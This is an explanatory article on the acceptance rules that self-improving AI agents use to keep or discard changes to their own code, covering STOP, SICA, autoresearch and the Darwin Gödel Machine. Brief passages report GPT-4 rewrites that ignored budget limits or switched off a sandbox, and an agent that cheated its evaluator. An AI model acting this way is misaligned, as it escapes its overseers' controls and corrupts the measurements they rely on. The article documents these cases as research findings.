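# How self-improving AI agents decide which of their own changes to keep

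## The self-modification loop and the decision to keep a change

A self-improving AI agent is a program that changes its own code, prompts or tools and then works with the changed version, including when it makes its next change. Many of these agents write software, and because they are software themselves, rewriting the agent takes skills similar to those needed to fix a bug in somebody else's repository. Research on such agents built on large language models began in about 2023, when the Self-Taught Optimizer appeared, and has grown quickly. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) counted 108 methods by which coding agents update themselves from experience: two from 2023, six from 2024, 25 from 2025 and 75 from 2026, before the third quarter of that year had ended.

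Only 14 of the 108 mainly retrain the language model. The rest change the scaffold, which is the program that prompts the model, gives it tools and handles its output. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes scaffold changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights.

### The loop

The systems differ in detail, but nearly all of them repeat the same steps:

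1. The agent proposes a change to its own scaffold and writes the code for it. The modified version is a candidate.
2. A script checks that the candidate runs at all.
3. An evaluator, meaning the code or test set that turns a candidate into a score, runs it on a set of tasks.
4. An acceptance rule determines whether the candidate stays.
5. A parent-selection rule picks the version to modify next, and the loop starts again.

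*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from a simple coding agent with one tool that ran shell commands and another that could only display or overwrite a whole file. During the run, the agent gave itself an edit tool that displays chosen lines and replaces chosen strings. When an agent proposes such a change, the version now in use, with the old tool, is the incumbent, and the version with the new tool is the candidate. In an invented example, the development set (the tasks whose scores the acceptance rule may use) contains 60 tasks, of which the incumbent solves 12 and the candidate solves 15.

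Keeping the new tool may be a mistake. Language models give different answers on different runs, so solving three extra tasks may be luck. The tool may also suit these 60 tasks and few others. A plausible idea is weak evidence that the tool works well, because Zhang and colleagues found that different implementations of the same edit-tool idea could perform very differently.

What a developer wants to know is the expected gain on later work, which Zhou and colleagues define as

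$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(\text{candidate}, q; B) - s(\text{incumbent}, q; B)\,\big]$$

Here $q$ is a task drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the range of work the agent is intended for, $s$ is the score on that task, and $B$ is an execution budget that both versions share. Nobody observes $\Delta J$ directly, so it is estimated on a development set of a few dozen or a few hundred tasks, which the loop often reuses every round. Careful researchers therefore keep a held-out set of tasks, which the search does not use to propose changes, to check whether a gain is real.

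### Proof as an acceptance rule

The strictest acceptance rule is older than language models. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has found a formal proof that the rewrite raises its expected utility. The program starts with a problem solver, which can be mediocre, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and the utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect between the present moment $t$ and the end of its life $T$:

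$$u = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\Big]$$

Computing costs count against utility, including the cost of searching for proofs.

The searcher generates pairs, each made up of a possible rewrite and a proof. A rewrite runs only if its proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem, which in simplified form reads

$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep running the present program})$$

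This rule is unusual because its right-hand side includes the value of letting the present program keep searching, since it might find a better rewrite later. A rewrite that passes is therefore better than waiting for an alternative, as well as better than never changing. Schmidhuber proves this as a global optimality theorem, assuming the axioms are consistent and relative to the given utility function and initial proof searcher.

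Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines. Over a long life, the rewrite is certain to save more time than the switch takes, whatever the exact utilities. A proof about the edit tool, by contrast, would have to derive from axioms how a language model with billions of weights will behave when its tools change, on software problems that nobody has reported yet. Zhang and colleagues consider proofs of this kind impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. They point out that even a plainly sensible addition, such as a tool for running tests, can confuse an agent if the tool was optimized for a different setup.

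Proving that a change is valuable would require a formal model of a complex learning system, and no such model is available. Randomness is not the obstacle, because the axioms can include probabilities, as *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes clear. Even unlimited computing would not make every improvement provable, since Gödel's incompleteness results show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. The machine has to pass over every improvement whose value it cannot prove, which would be nearly all of them for an agent built on a language model.

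The builders of working systems replaced proof with measurement. They run candidates on tasks and use the scores to decide which to keep or, in Wu and colleagues' version, require candidates to pass a statistical test with a controlled chance of error. Measurement gives up the certainty of proof. A benchmark score also covers less than the target theorem, because it measures performance on current tasks and leaves out the value of continuing to search and, at least directly, how good the candidate will be at making further changes.

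### Four choices in an acceptance rule

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) call deciding which self-modifications to accept a central challenge for self-improving agents. This decision involves four choices: what minimum standard a candidate must meet, what the evaluator measures, which version the candidate is compared with, and whether rejected or weaker variants remain available.

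Systems usually at least run a simple test of whether the candidate works. The Darwin Gödel Machine stores only agents that compile and can still edit a codebase. One experiment suggests that such checks matter a lot. ELITE, a system described in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), compiles and imports each candidate, runs a set of fixed assertions, and briefly tests tool calls and the main execution flow before accepting a new version. The final agent averaged 76.1% across three coding benchmarks with these checks and 52.0% without them, which was below the starting agent's 62.7%. The two results for the final agent are means of three runs.

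Most systems judge a change by some form of the share of development tasks solved, but ELITE scores no candidates during the search. In each round it writes several candidates from the same parent (seven by default). A language model then reads their code and combines the compatible parts into one new version, which replaces the parent if it passes the checks. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering problems, this raised the success rate from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which had used those 60 tasks to guide their search, reached 86.7% and 88.3% with the same model, each after about 800 task evaluations. However, a large gain on development tasks can carry over poorly to other tasks. On two other benchmarks, which none of the three systems had used, ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 percentage points, while the other two stayed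 within 1.5 points of their starting scores.

An agent that doesn't measure its changes can keep ones that make it worse. Ren and colleagues scored one ELITE run after it had finished and found that two of its accepted updates had lowered the success rate, though the rate rose from 60.0% to 86.7% over the whole run. They also scored seven candidates from a single parent. Six solved between 76.7% and 83.3% of the tasks, and the other solved 3.3%.

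Whether a candidate is kept can depend on what it is compared with. In the edit-tool example, the candidate solves 15 tasks and the incumbent solves 12. If an earlier variant on another branch had solved 16, the candidate would beat its parent but not the best variant so far. A rule could also use a fixed threshold, or skip the comparison at that point and admit every candidate that works.

Under greedy acceptance, the system keeps or builds on a candidate only if it has the best measured score so far. Other systems keep an archive of past variants, including ones that are not the best, from which later changes can branch. An archive splits acceptance into separate decisions, because a variant can be stored without ever becoming a parent, and it can become a parent many times without being the version that the developers finally use. The choice of parent matters a great deal with an archive,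 whereas greedy acceptance leaves only one version to build on. In Wang and colleagues' system, each step also involves a choice between creating a new variant and testing an existing one on one more task. Earlier systems tested every new variant immediately on a batch of tasks.

### Four ways to get it wrong

Keeping a change that does not improve true performance is a false acceptance. Wu and colleagues include both harmful changes and those with zero effect in this category. They control such errors over a whole run because accepted changes affect what comes next. Developers can often restore an old version, but they cannot always recover the resources spent or the improvements that different choices would have made possible.

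A rule can also reject a good change. A stricter rule tends to accept fewer bad changes but reject more good ones, and a rule that rejects every change never accepts a bad one. A low rate of bad changes therefore means little unless we also know how many good ones the rule accepted. Testing on more tasks reduces both errors but takes longer, and a single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

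Getting stuck on a local best is harder to notice, because each decision can be correct. Suppose the new edit tool at first lowers the score because the agent's prompt still describes the old one. Rewriting the prompt would turn the loss into a large gain. Greedy acceptance discards the tool before the new prompt is tried, so the search never reaches the better agent. The discarded variant was a stepping stone, a lower-scoring agent that could have led to a better one.

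The last error is losing the ability to make further changes. The agent edits its own code, so if it breaks its edit tool, it may be unable to repair it. When Wang and colleagues ran an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, on SWE-bench Verified, it hit repeated errors after using 45% of its budget and made no more modifications. An archive of earlier versions makes this kind of failure less serious, because the search can return to an ancestor that still works.

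If its axioms are true, the Gödel machine avoids three of these four errors. Its proof requirement rules out harmful rewrites, its comparison with continued search deals with local optima, and its utility function covers the effect of a rewrite on all later rewrites. But it still rejects every good change that it cannot prove is worth making. Rules based on measurement accept far more changes but are open to all four errors.

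### SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

SWE-bench Verified, one of two benchmarks that recur throughout this research, consists of 500 real GitHub issues that human experts reviewed to make sure they are solvable. The agent receives the repository and the issue description, and unit tests determine whether its patch works.

According to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* description, Polyglot consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from the programming site Exercism, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. A model gets two attempts at each exercise, and if the first fails, it can use the unit-test results in the second.

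Claude Opus 5 led Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard on September 1, 2026, with 97.0%, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated. Published Polyglot results are older. Steel.dev (2026) reported that GPT-5 still led the official leaderboard in June 2026 with 88.0%, while the aggregator There's An AI For That lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 89.4% in a ranking last updated in November 2025. More recently, an agent improved by ELITE and running on Claude Opus 5.5 solved 78% of a 50-task subset, but this result should not be ranked with the others because it used only a subset of the tasks and a different scaffold.

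Scores in experiments on acceptance rules are often much lower than those of the best current agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini, which got one attempt per exercise instead of two. Claude Opus 5 reached its 97.0% in a minimal scaffold with a shell as its only tool, so most of the gap comes from the model. Experiments that give competing rules the same model and a similar budget can show which rule works better, but not what the best agents can do now.

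## Keeping only the best scorer

Greedy acceptance, which builds only on the highest scorer, is the simplest rule based on measurement. Early self-improving agents used it, and many automated research loops still do in 2026. The rule takes only a line or two of code, but systems differ in where they put that code and which versions it compares.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, wrote a program that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to rewrite itself. They call this kind of program an improver. An improver $I$ takes a solution $s$ (a piece of code), a utility function $u$ that scores solutions, and a language model $L$, and it returns a new solution:

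$$s' = I(u, s, L)$$

A good improver returns code that scores much higher than the code it received. Since an improver is also a piece of code, one improver can work on another, as long as there is a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by the solutions it produces on a set of downstream tasks $D$, each with its own utility function and starting solution. They call the average the meta-utility:

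$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u\big(I(u,s,L)\big)$$

For example, an improver that produces solutions scoring 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on three tasks has a meta-utility of 0.7.

In each round of STOP, the current improver receives its own source code as the solution and the meta-utility as the score to raise:

$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L)$$

Whatever program the improver returns becomes the next improver, which rewrites itself in the same way. The loop keeps one improver at a time and runs for a number of rounds the researchers set in advance.

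The researchers wrote only the first version, the seed improver. It prompts the language model for a batch of new programs, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. This last step is the acceptance rule. It is part of the code that GPT-4 rewrites, so from the second round on, GPT-4 may have written the rule that picks the next improver.

GPT-4 wrote new improvers. After ten rounds, one of them kept the three best solutions it had found, whereas the seed improver had returned only the best one. It also switched between low and high temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. GPT-4 added the switching in the seventh round and, in the eighth, a counter to track which temperature was working better.

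GPT-4's most common proposal was beam search, which keeps several good solutions and tries to extend each one. Another program decided which stored solution to modify next by adding a bonus to each score:

$$\text{score} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the program has picked that solution and $N$ is the total number of picks, so a solution picked less often gets a larger bonus. GPT-4 had, in effect, written a parent-selection rule.

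It also tried simulated annealing, a classic search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate in order to escape a local best. If a candidate's score differs from the current one by $\Delta$, the probability of accepting it is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\big(1, e^{\Delta/T}\big)$$

where $T$ is a second kind of temperature, which normally falls during the search. At $T = 1$, where GPT-4's version starts, a candidate that scores 0.1 lower gets in about 90% of the time. At $T = 0.1$ it would get in 37% of the time. GPT-4's code has a flaw, though. It stores the most recently accepted solution in a variable named `best_solution` and returns that at the end, so it can discard a better solution that it found earlier.

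Not all of these strategies were selected as the next improver. Some of GPT-4's other rewrites ignored budget limits or switched off a sandbox.

### Gains with GPT-4, losses with weaker models

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each ten-bit string is labelled according to whether it has an odd or even number of ones in certain secret positions, but a few of the labels are wrong. A program sees labelled examples and must predict the labels of new strings, so random guessing scores 50%. Zelikman and colleagues chose this puzzle partly because it is less well known, so GPT-4 was less likely to recall a solution from the web.

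During the search, a solution's score was its average accuracy on 20 instances of the puzzle. The set $D$ contained five identical copies of the task, because an improver that calls a language model can return different code each time. The researchers then tested the improvers on 50 new instances. Across five independent runs with GPT-4, average accuracy on the new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement.

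The seed improver began at about 61%. A hand-written greedy improver, which repeatedly picked the best proposal and built on it until its budget ran out, averaged 64.2% over ten runs. A single attempt with no scoring averaged 57.7%, or 49.6% with failed programs included. Five runs is a small sample, but each round of each run took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

Zelikman and colleagues also took one of the better improvers after four rounds and applied it to five other tasks without further changes. It beat the seed improver on all of them:

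| Task | Starting solution | Seed improver | Improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (satisfying a logical formula) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Maxcut (splitting a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

GPT-4 could not tailor the improver to the parity puzzle, because its prompt for rewriting an improver had placeholders where the puzzle and its solution would go. But the researchers picked a strong improver for this test, so the table shows what a good run can produce rather than a typical result.

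With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, the same loop made results worse on average. Only three of 25 runs gained at least 3%. Results with Mixtral, a model with downloadable weights, also declined, but more gradually, partly because many of its changes were small and mostly harmless, such as better documentation.

### How a loop that picks the best can get worse

Scores can decline even though the loop picks the highest scorer in every round, partly because the seed improver compares the new proposals only with each other. Suppose the incumbent has a meta-utility of 0.65 and the model writes four candidates that score 0.40, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.61. The candidate with 0.61 wins and replaces a better program. The weaker program then writes its own successor, so the decline can compound, and STOP keeps no older version to return to.

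Adding the incumbent to the comparison would fix this problem, but choosing by meta-utility can still select the wrong improver. Meta-utility measures how well an improver works on downstream tasks, and an improver that is good at those may be bad at rewriting improvers. For example, some GPT-3.5 candidates replaced strings in randomly chosen lines of code. A short solution to a downstream task often still worked after these edits, but the improver's longer code did not.

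GPT-3.5 also produced broken improvers that returned their input unchanged. When most of the other candidates made things worse, one of these could earn the top score. The loop then selected it, and progress stopped.

Zelikman and colleagues do define a score that covers self-improvement as well, although their experiments used the simpler meta-utility. The definition applies to a program $M$ that takes a utility function and writes a solution from scratch. With $\tilde{u}(M)$ as its average score on downstream tasks,

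$$u^{\lambda}(M) = \begin{cases} \tilde{u}(M) & \text{with probability } \lambda \\ u^{\lambda}\big(M(u^{\lambda})\big) & \text{with probability } 1-\lambda \end{cases}$$

This works like a repeated coin toss. On heads, $M$ works on a downstream task and receives the resulting score. On tails, $M$ writes a successor, and the toss repeats for that successor. If heads has a probability of 0.25, a measurement uses four programs on average, three that write successors and one that does the task. A program can score well here only if its descendants also do well, but each measurement takes more computation.

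A high meta-utility can also be partly luck, since the loop searches a huge space of programs using few tasks. A theorem by Zelikman and colleagues bounds this error. With $n$ independently drawn tasks, the meta-utility of every improver up to $l$ characters long is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, within $\epsilon$ of its true expected score, where

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{l\ln|\Sigma| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

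and $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different characters available. The improver with the highest meta-utility is then at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the truly best one. For programs of 1,000 characters with 100 possible characters, guaranteeing an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 with 95% confidence would take about 460,000 tasks. This is a worst case over every possible program, and the real error is probably much smaller. But five copies of one task give essentially no guarantee of this kind.

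GPT-4's gains show that the loop can still work if the model proposes good enough candidates. All three models started with the same acceptance rule but differed in the quality of their candidates, and the rule offered little protection when most of them were bad.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied greedy selection to SICA, a full software agent that can edit its entire codebase. SICA started with tools for opening and overwriting files and running shell commands, several sub-agents, and an overseer model that could stop it if it got stuck. A loop outside the agent selects the best version, whereas STOP put this selection step inside the program being revised.

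The loop scores each version on accuracy, cost and speed. If $p$ is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, $c$ is the cost per problem in dollars, and $t$ is the time per problem in seconds, the utility is

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

The loop cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves that attempt's utility, so partial work still gets some credit. Under this formula, one percentage point of accuracy is worth as much as saving 20 cents or six seconds per problem.

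After scoring the newest agent $A_i$, the loop finds the best agent so far:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_{j \in \{0,\dots,i\}} U(A_j)$$

Agent $A_{\hat{\imath}}$ then looks through the results of all previous versions, picks an improvement and implements it in its own code, which produces $A_{i+1}$. SICA keeps an archive mainly as a record for the agent to read. Failed versions stay there as examples of what not to do, and only the best version can become a parent.

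This rule protects SICA from the kind of decline that occurred in STOP. A bad candidate wastes a round, but the next change starts from the best earlier agent, so later versions do not build on the bad change.

Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 iterations, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a cost of about $7,000. The benchmarks included 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, on which accuracy rose from 17% at the start to 53% at iteration 14 and ended at 51%. The path was uneven:

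| Iteration | SWE-bench Verified | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Utility from SWE-bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | $1.91 | 130.2 s | 0.429 |
| 1 | 14% | $1.71 | 123.8 s | 0.424 |
| 2 | 17% | $2.45 | 151.4 s | 0.398 |
| 3 | 22% | $1.84 | 126.9 s | 0.458 |
| 4 | 38% | $2.70 | 148.3 s | 0.499 |
| 5 | 30% | $2.17 | 134.8 s | 0.483 |
| 6 | 37% | $2.21 | 134.1 s | 0.518 |
| 7 | 33% | $2.15 | 134.9 s | 0.499 |
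| 8 | 27% | $2.03 | 128.5 s | 0.477 |
| 9 | 47% | $2.03 | 126.3 s | 0.579 |
| 10 | 46% | $1.77 | 107.0 s | 0.597 |
| 11 | 44% | $2.25 | 129.6 s | 0.556 |
| 12 | 44% | $1.58 | 103.9 s | 0.594 |
| 13 | 27% | $1.66 | 113.3 s | 0.499 |
| 14 | 53% | $2.20 | 117.1 s | 0.612 |
| 15 | 51% | $1.70 | 114.5 s | 0.617 |

The last column shows the formula applied to SWE-bench accuracy alone, without the timeout penalty. The actual loop also counted three other benchmarks, and the cost and time figures are averages over all four, so the column only approximates the scores the loop used.

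Iteration 15 solved fewer tasks than iteration 14 but scored higher, 0.617 against 0.612, because it was 50 cents cheaper and slightly faster per problem. The order stays the same if $p$ is the plain average of all four benchmarks.

The fall to 27% at iteration 13 did no lasting harm. By the approximate scores, iteration 10 was still the best agent, so it would have been the parent of iteration 14, which reached 53%. Seven of the 15 candidates set a new best on this measure. The other eight influenced later agents only through what those agents learned from reading about them.

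The published algorithm returns the last agent rather than the best one, so it can return an agent from one of these dips. If the run had ended after iteration 13, the algorithm would have returned an agent that solved 27% of the tasks, although the archive held one that solved 47%. A developer can easily avoid this by returning the best agent in the archive.

### How much SICA improved

The rise from 17% to 53% overstates how much better the agent became at solving software problems. The five-minute limit kept early scores lower than expected for the underlying model, and Robeyns and colleagues attribute much of the initial improvement to faster file editing and lower costs. SICA started with a tool that could only overwrite whole files, so it gained a lot from writing itself better editing tools. With more time per problem, the starting agent would probably have scored higher and the gain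 would have been smaller.

The 53% also comes from one run and from the same 50 tasks that guided the search, with no held-out set to show how much of the gain would carry over. The other benchmarks suggest that some of the improvement was general. At iteration 9, SICA wrote a tool for finding where code defines a symbol. In the same iteration, its score on a code-navigation benchmark rose from 33% to 40%, and its SWE-bench accuracy rose from 27% to 47%. Over the whole run, its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems, rose only from 65% to 71%.

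In a second experiment, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the GPQA Diamond science questions, SICA hardly improved. The starting agent already averaged 76%, and in many runs it handed each problem to a sub-agent running OpenAI's o3-mini, which by itself scores 87% on AIME and 79% on GPQA. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of SICA's additions interrupted o3-mini's reasoning and lowered the score. When the model solves the problems almost entirely by itself, changes to the scaffold have little effect on the score, so an acceptance rule has little basis for choosing among them.

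The researchers also had trouble getting good ideas from the agent. Early features strongly influenced later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. If SICA started with a poor idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, its later suggestions tended to be worse too. The project's to-do list, in Ecosyste.ms' copy of *self_improving_coding_agent*, includes reducing the variation between runs that this causes. Choosing the best agent after each round does not solve the problem, because it can only select from the ideas the agent has.

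### Keep or revert: autoresearch

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, March 2026) uses the simplest form of greedy acceptance. It gives a coding agent a small but working setup for training a language model and lets the agent experiment overnight. The agent changes the training code of this much smaller model, not its own code, so autoresearch is not a self-improving agent in the strict sense. However, a self-improving agent could use its acceptance rule unchanged.

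The setup has three main files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and the agent may not modify it. The second contains the model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third contains plain-English instructions for the agent, which a person writes and revises.

Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes and then measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text set aside for testing. A lower number means the model predicts the text better. The agent keeps the change if the number falls and discards it otherwise. The loop runs about 12 experiments an hour, or around 100 in a night.

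Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, makes the rule easy to follow. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) uses a similar loop, prompting the agent to commit each change before running it, keep the commit if the metric improves, and revert it if the result is worse or the program crashes. Each change is therefore compared with the current best version, which the agent can restore exactly. Unlike in STOP, the best recorded score can never get worse.

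True performance can still get worse, because the loop keeps any change that improves the measured score, even by luck. The agent also tests against the same validation data hundreds of times, so it can improve the validation metric without improving what the metric is supposed to measure. According to *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), people who scaled up the loop saw this as its main weakness.

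Karpathy's results suggest that many of the gains were real. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. When Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model, it trained 11% faster. This is a useful check because the search had not used the larger model. But it tests the 20 changes together, so some of them could still be useless or slightly harmful. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* (Garry's List) describes another run, in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments.

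The five-minute limit also affects which changes the agent keeps. It makes experiments comparable even when the agent changes the model's size, but the agent will reject a change that slows early training and improves the result only after an hour. Karpathy notes that the loop finds the best model for a particular machine within that time, so people with different hardware cannot compare their results directly.

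Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered automated machine learning, in which companies such as Google have long used programs to search for better models and settings. This is a fair description of the acceptance rule, which is ordinary hill climbing: keep a change if it improves the score, and otherwise undo it. Karpathy replied that older systems mostly relied on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to propose changes, whereas a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments.

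Keep-or-revert loops may also narrow what the agent tries. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), a case study of a similar loop, concludes that reverting every failed change "structurally imposes greedy hill-climbing" and visibly affects the hypotheses the agent proposes. *Rehearse* (2026) describes a related problem, the "confidence cliff", in which the agent's judgment about what to try next becomes more committed and less reliable as successes accumulate. *Rehearse* addresses this by having a judge compare several possible changes with the outcomes of similar past attempts, and training only the most promising one.

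The same pattern appeared in the older systems. SICA's early ideas shaped its later ones, and Zelikman and colleagues saw GPT-4's rewrites become less creative over the rounds, as later rewrites mostly refined the existing design. These observations don't prove that greedy acceptance is the cause, since the easy improvements may run out first. But Karpathy considers it a limitation that autoresearch has a single agent following a single path. He wants the next version to have many agents exploring different changes in parallel, like a research community.

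## Keeping every variant that still works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) stores every variant that still works and can build on any of them, which lets it explore many lines of changes. Low-scoring variants also enter the archive, but the system is less likely to choose them as parents. Zhang and colleagues presented the DGM at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, and several later systems copy its archive or use the DGM as a baseline.

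### One round of the DGM

The archive starts with a single, simple coding agent. Each round then has five steps:

1. A program outside the agents draws parents from the archive at random, with better odds for some agents than for others. It draws two at a time on SWE-bench and four on Polyglot.
2. OpenAI's o1 model studies a task that the parent failed and suggests one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
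4. The evaluator runs the child on coding tasks.
5. If the child runs and can still edit a codebase, the outer program adds it to the archive with its score. Otherwise it discards the child.

In the diagnosis step, o1 receives the parent's code, the log of the failed attempt, the parent's patch, the benchmark's hidden tests and the test results. It must then propose an improvement that would help on any repository and write it up as a GitHub issue. The parent works on this issue much as it would on a benchmark task. A key assumption of Zhang and colleagues is that agents with better benchmark scores are also better at modifying themselves.

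Showing o1 the hidden tests could put answers into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this, although an agent in a separate experiment did cheat its evaluator.

### The minimum standard

A child that cannot edit code would be useless as a parent, because it could not carry out the third step. Apart from requiring this ability, the DGM sets no minimum score. A child enters the archive even if it solves fewer tasks than its parent or the agent that started the run.

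Even so, only 51.3% of the new agents in the main SWE-bench run, or about 41 out of 80, could still edit code.

Harmful changes can easily get into an archive like this, but a false acceptance matters less than it does under greedy acceptance. A bad variant wastes the resources spent testing it and does no further damage unless the DGM later picks it as a parent or the developers choose it as the final agent. Most of the selection therefore happens when the DGM picks parents.

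### The odds of becoming a parent

Each agent $i$ has a score $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1 and a number of working children $n_i$. Its weight in the draw is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

and the probability of drawing it is its share of the total weight, $p_i = w_i/\sum_j w_j$. The draw leaves out any agent with a perfect score.

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals 0.5 at a score of 50%. The number 10 sets the curve's steepness. The second factor lowers the weight of agents that the system has already built on. It is 1 for an agent with no working children, 1/2 with one and 1/5 with four.

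Suppose one agent solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children. Its weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Another solves 30% and has no working children, so its weight is 0.119 × 1 = 0.119. The weaker agent is slightly more likely to become a parent, and in an archive of only these two, the DGM would choose it 54% of the time.

| Score | No working children | One | Four | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
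| 20% | 0.047 | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.060 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 40% | 0.269 | 0.134 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 60% | 0.731 | 0.366 | 0.146 | 0.073 |

Score still matters a lot. With equal numbers of children, an agent scoring 50% is more than ten times as likely to become a parent as one scoring 20%. The stronger agent's weight falls below that of a 20% agent with no children only after it has produced ten working children.

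Every agent without a perfect score keeps some chance of being picked, so the DGM can return to an old branch at any time. In a large archive, however, it may rarely pick the best agent. If 40 agents score 30% and have one child each, and a new agent scores 50% and has none, the DGM picks the new agent only about 17% of the time, while greedy acceptance would build on it every time.

The formula also ignores how well an agent's working children perform, so four excellent children lower a parent's weight as much as four poor ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, by contrast, scores an agent by how well its descendants do. Broken children don't count in the formula, so an agent whose children keep failing keeps its full weight. This is helpful if the failures were bad luck, but wasteful if the agent is bad at editing itself.

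### Testing in stages

Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against $5 for 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini. The DGM saves money by testing an agent on more tasks only if its early results are good enough:

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 tasks | 10 tasks |
| Second | 50 more, if the agent can still edit code | 50 more, if it solves over 40% of the first 10 |
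| Third | 140 more, if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks in the archive's top two | None |

Most scores in the SWE-bench archive are therefore rough. If an agent's true success rate is $p$ and the evaluator tests it on $n$ randomly chosen tasks, the standard error of the score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an agent with a true success rate of 40%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6 points on 60 and 3.5 points on 200. The sigmoid amplifies these errors. On 60 tasks, the same agent could easily score 46% or 34%. Before the adjustment for children, a score of 46% gives it a weight of 0.40 and a score of 34% gives it a weight of 0.17, so luck alone can more than double its chance of becoming a parent.

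The DGM can tolerate some of this error because an agent that scores poorly by chance stays in the archive and may still be drawn later. The third stage also focuses the extra testing on the top-ranked agents, where a mistake would matter most because the developers will pick their final agent from that group.

Polyglot's second stage is stricter. If its ten exercises are typical, an agent that can solve half of all such exercises has a 38% chance of solving four or fewer, in which case it would not advance to the larger test.

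The 200 SWE-bench tasks also come from only three Python projects. The first 60 are from Django and Sphinx, and the other 140 are from Django and Astropy. An agent could rank highly in the archive partly because its tools suit these projects.

### What the main run produced

The main run on SWE-bench generated 80 new agents and cost about $22,000. The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, nearly matching the 51.0% that OpenHands, a human-designed agent, scored on the same 200 tasks with the same model. In April 2025, OpenHands was the highest-scoring open-source entry that the SWE-bench team had reproduced.

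Much of the improvement came from practical fixes. Besides the better edit tool, the winning lineage gained a check on the agent's patches. If a patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent resets the repository and tries again, up to three attempts in total. Later changes made the agent produce several solutions, use what it had learned from earlier attempts, and have a language model pick the best one.

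On Polyglot, the best agent gained 24 points on the development tasks, from 14.0% to 38.0%, but only 16.5 points on the full benchmark, where it reached 30.7%. The full benchmark includes the development tasks, so even the smaller gain is slightly overstated. If the agent again solved 19 of the 50 development exercises, it solved about 29% of the remaining 175. This is still around twice the starting agent's rate, so most of the improvement carried over to tasks outside the development set.

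Zhang and colleagues ran the Polyglot experiment three times to check its stability, and the final agents averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The SWE-bench result comes from one run.

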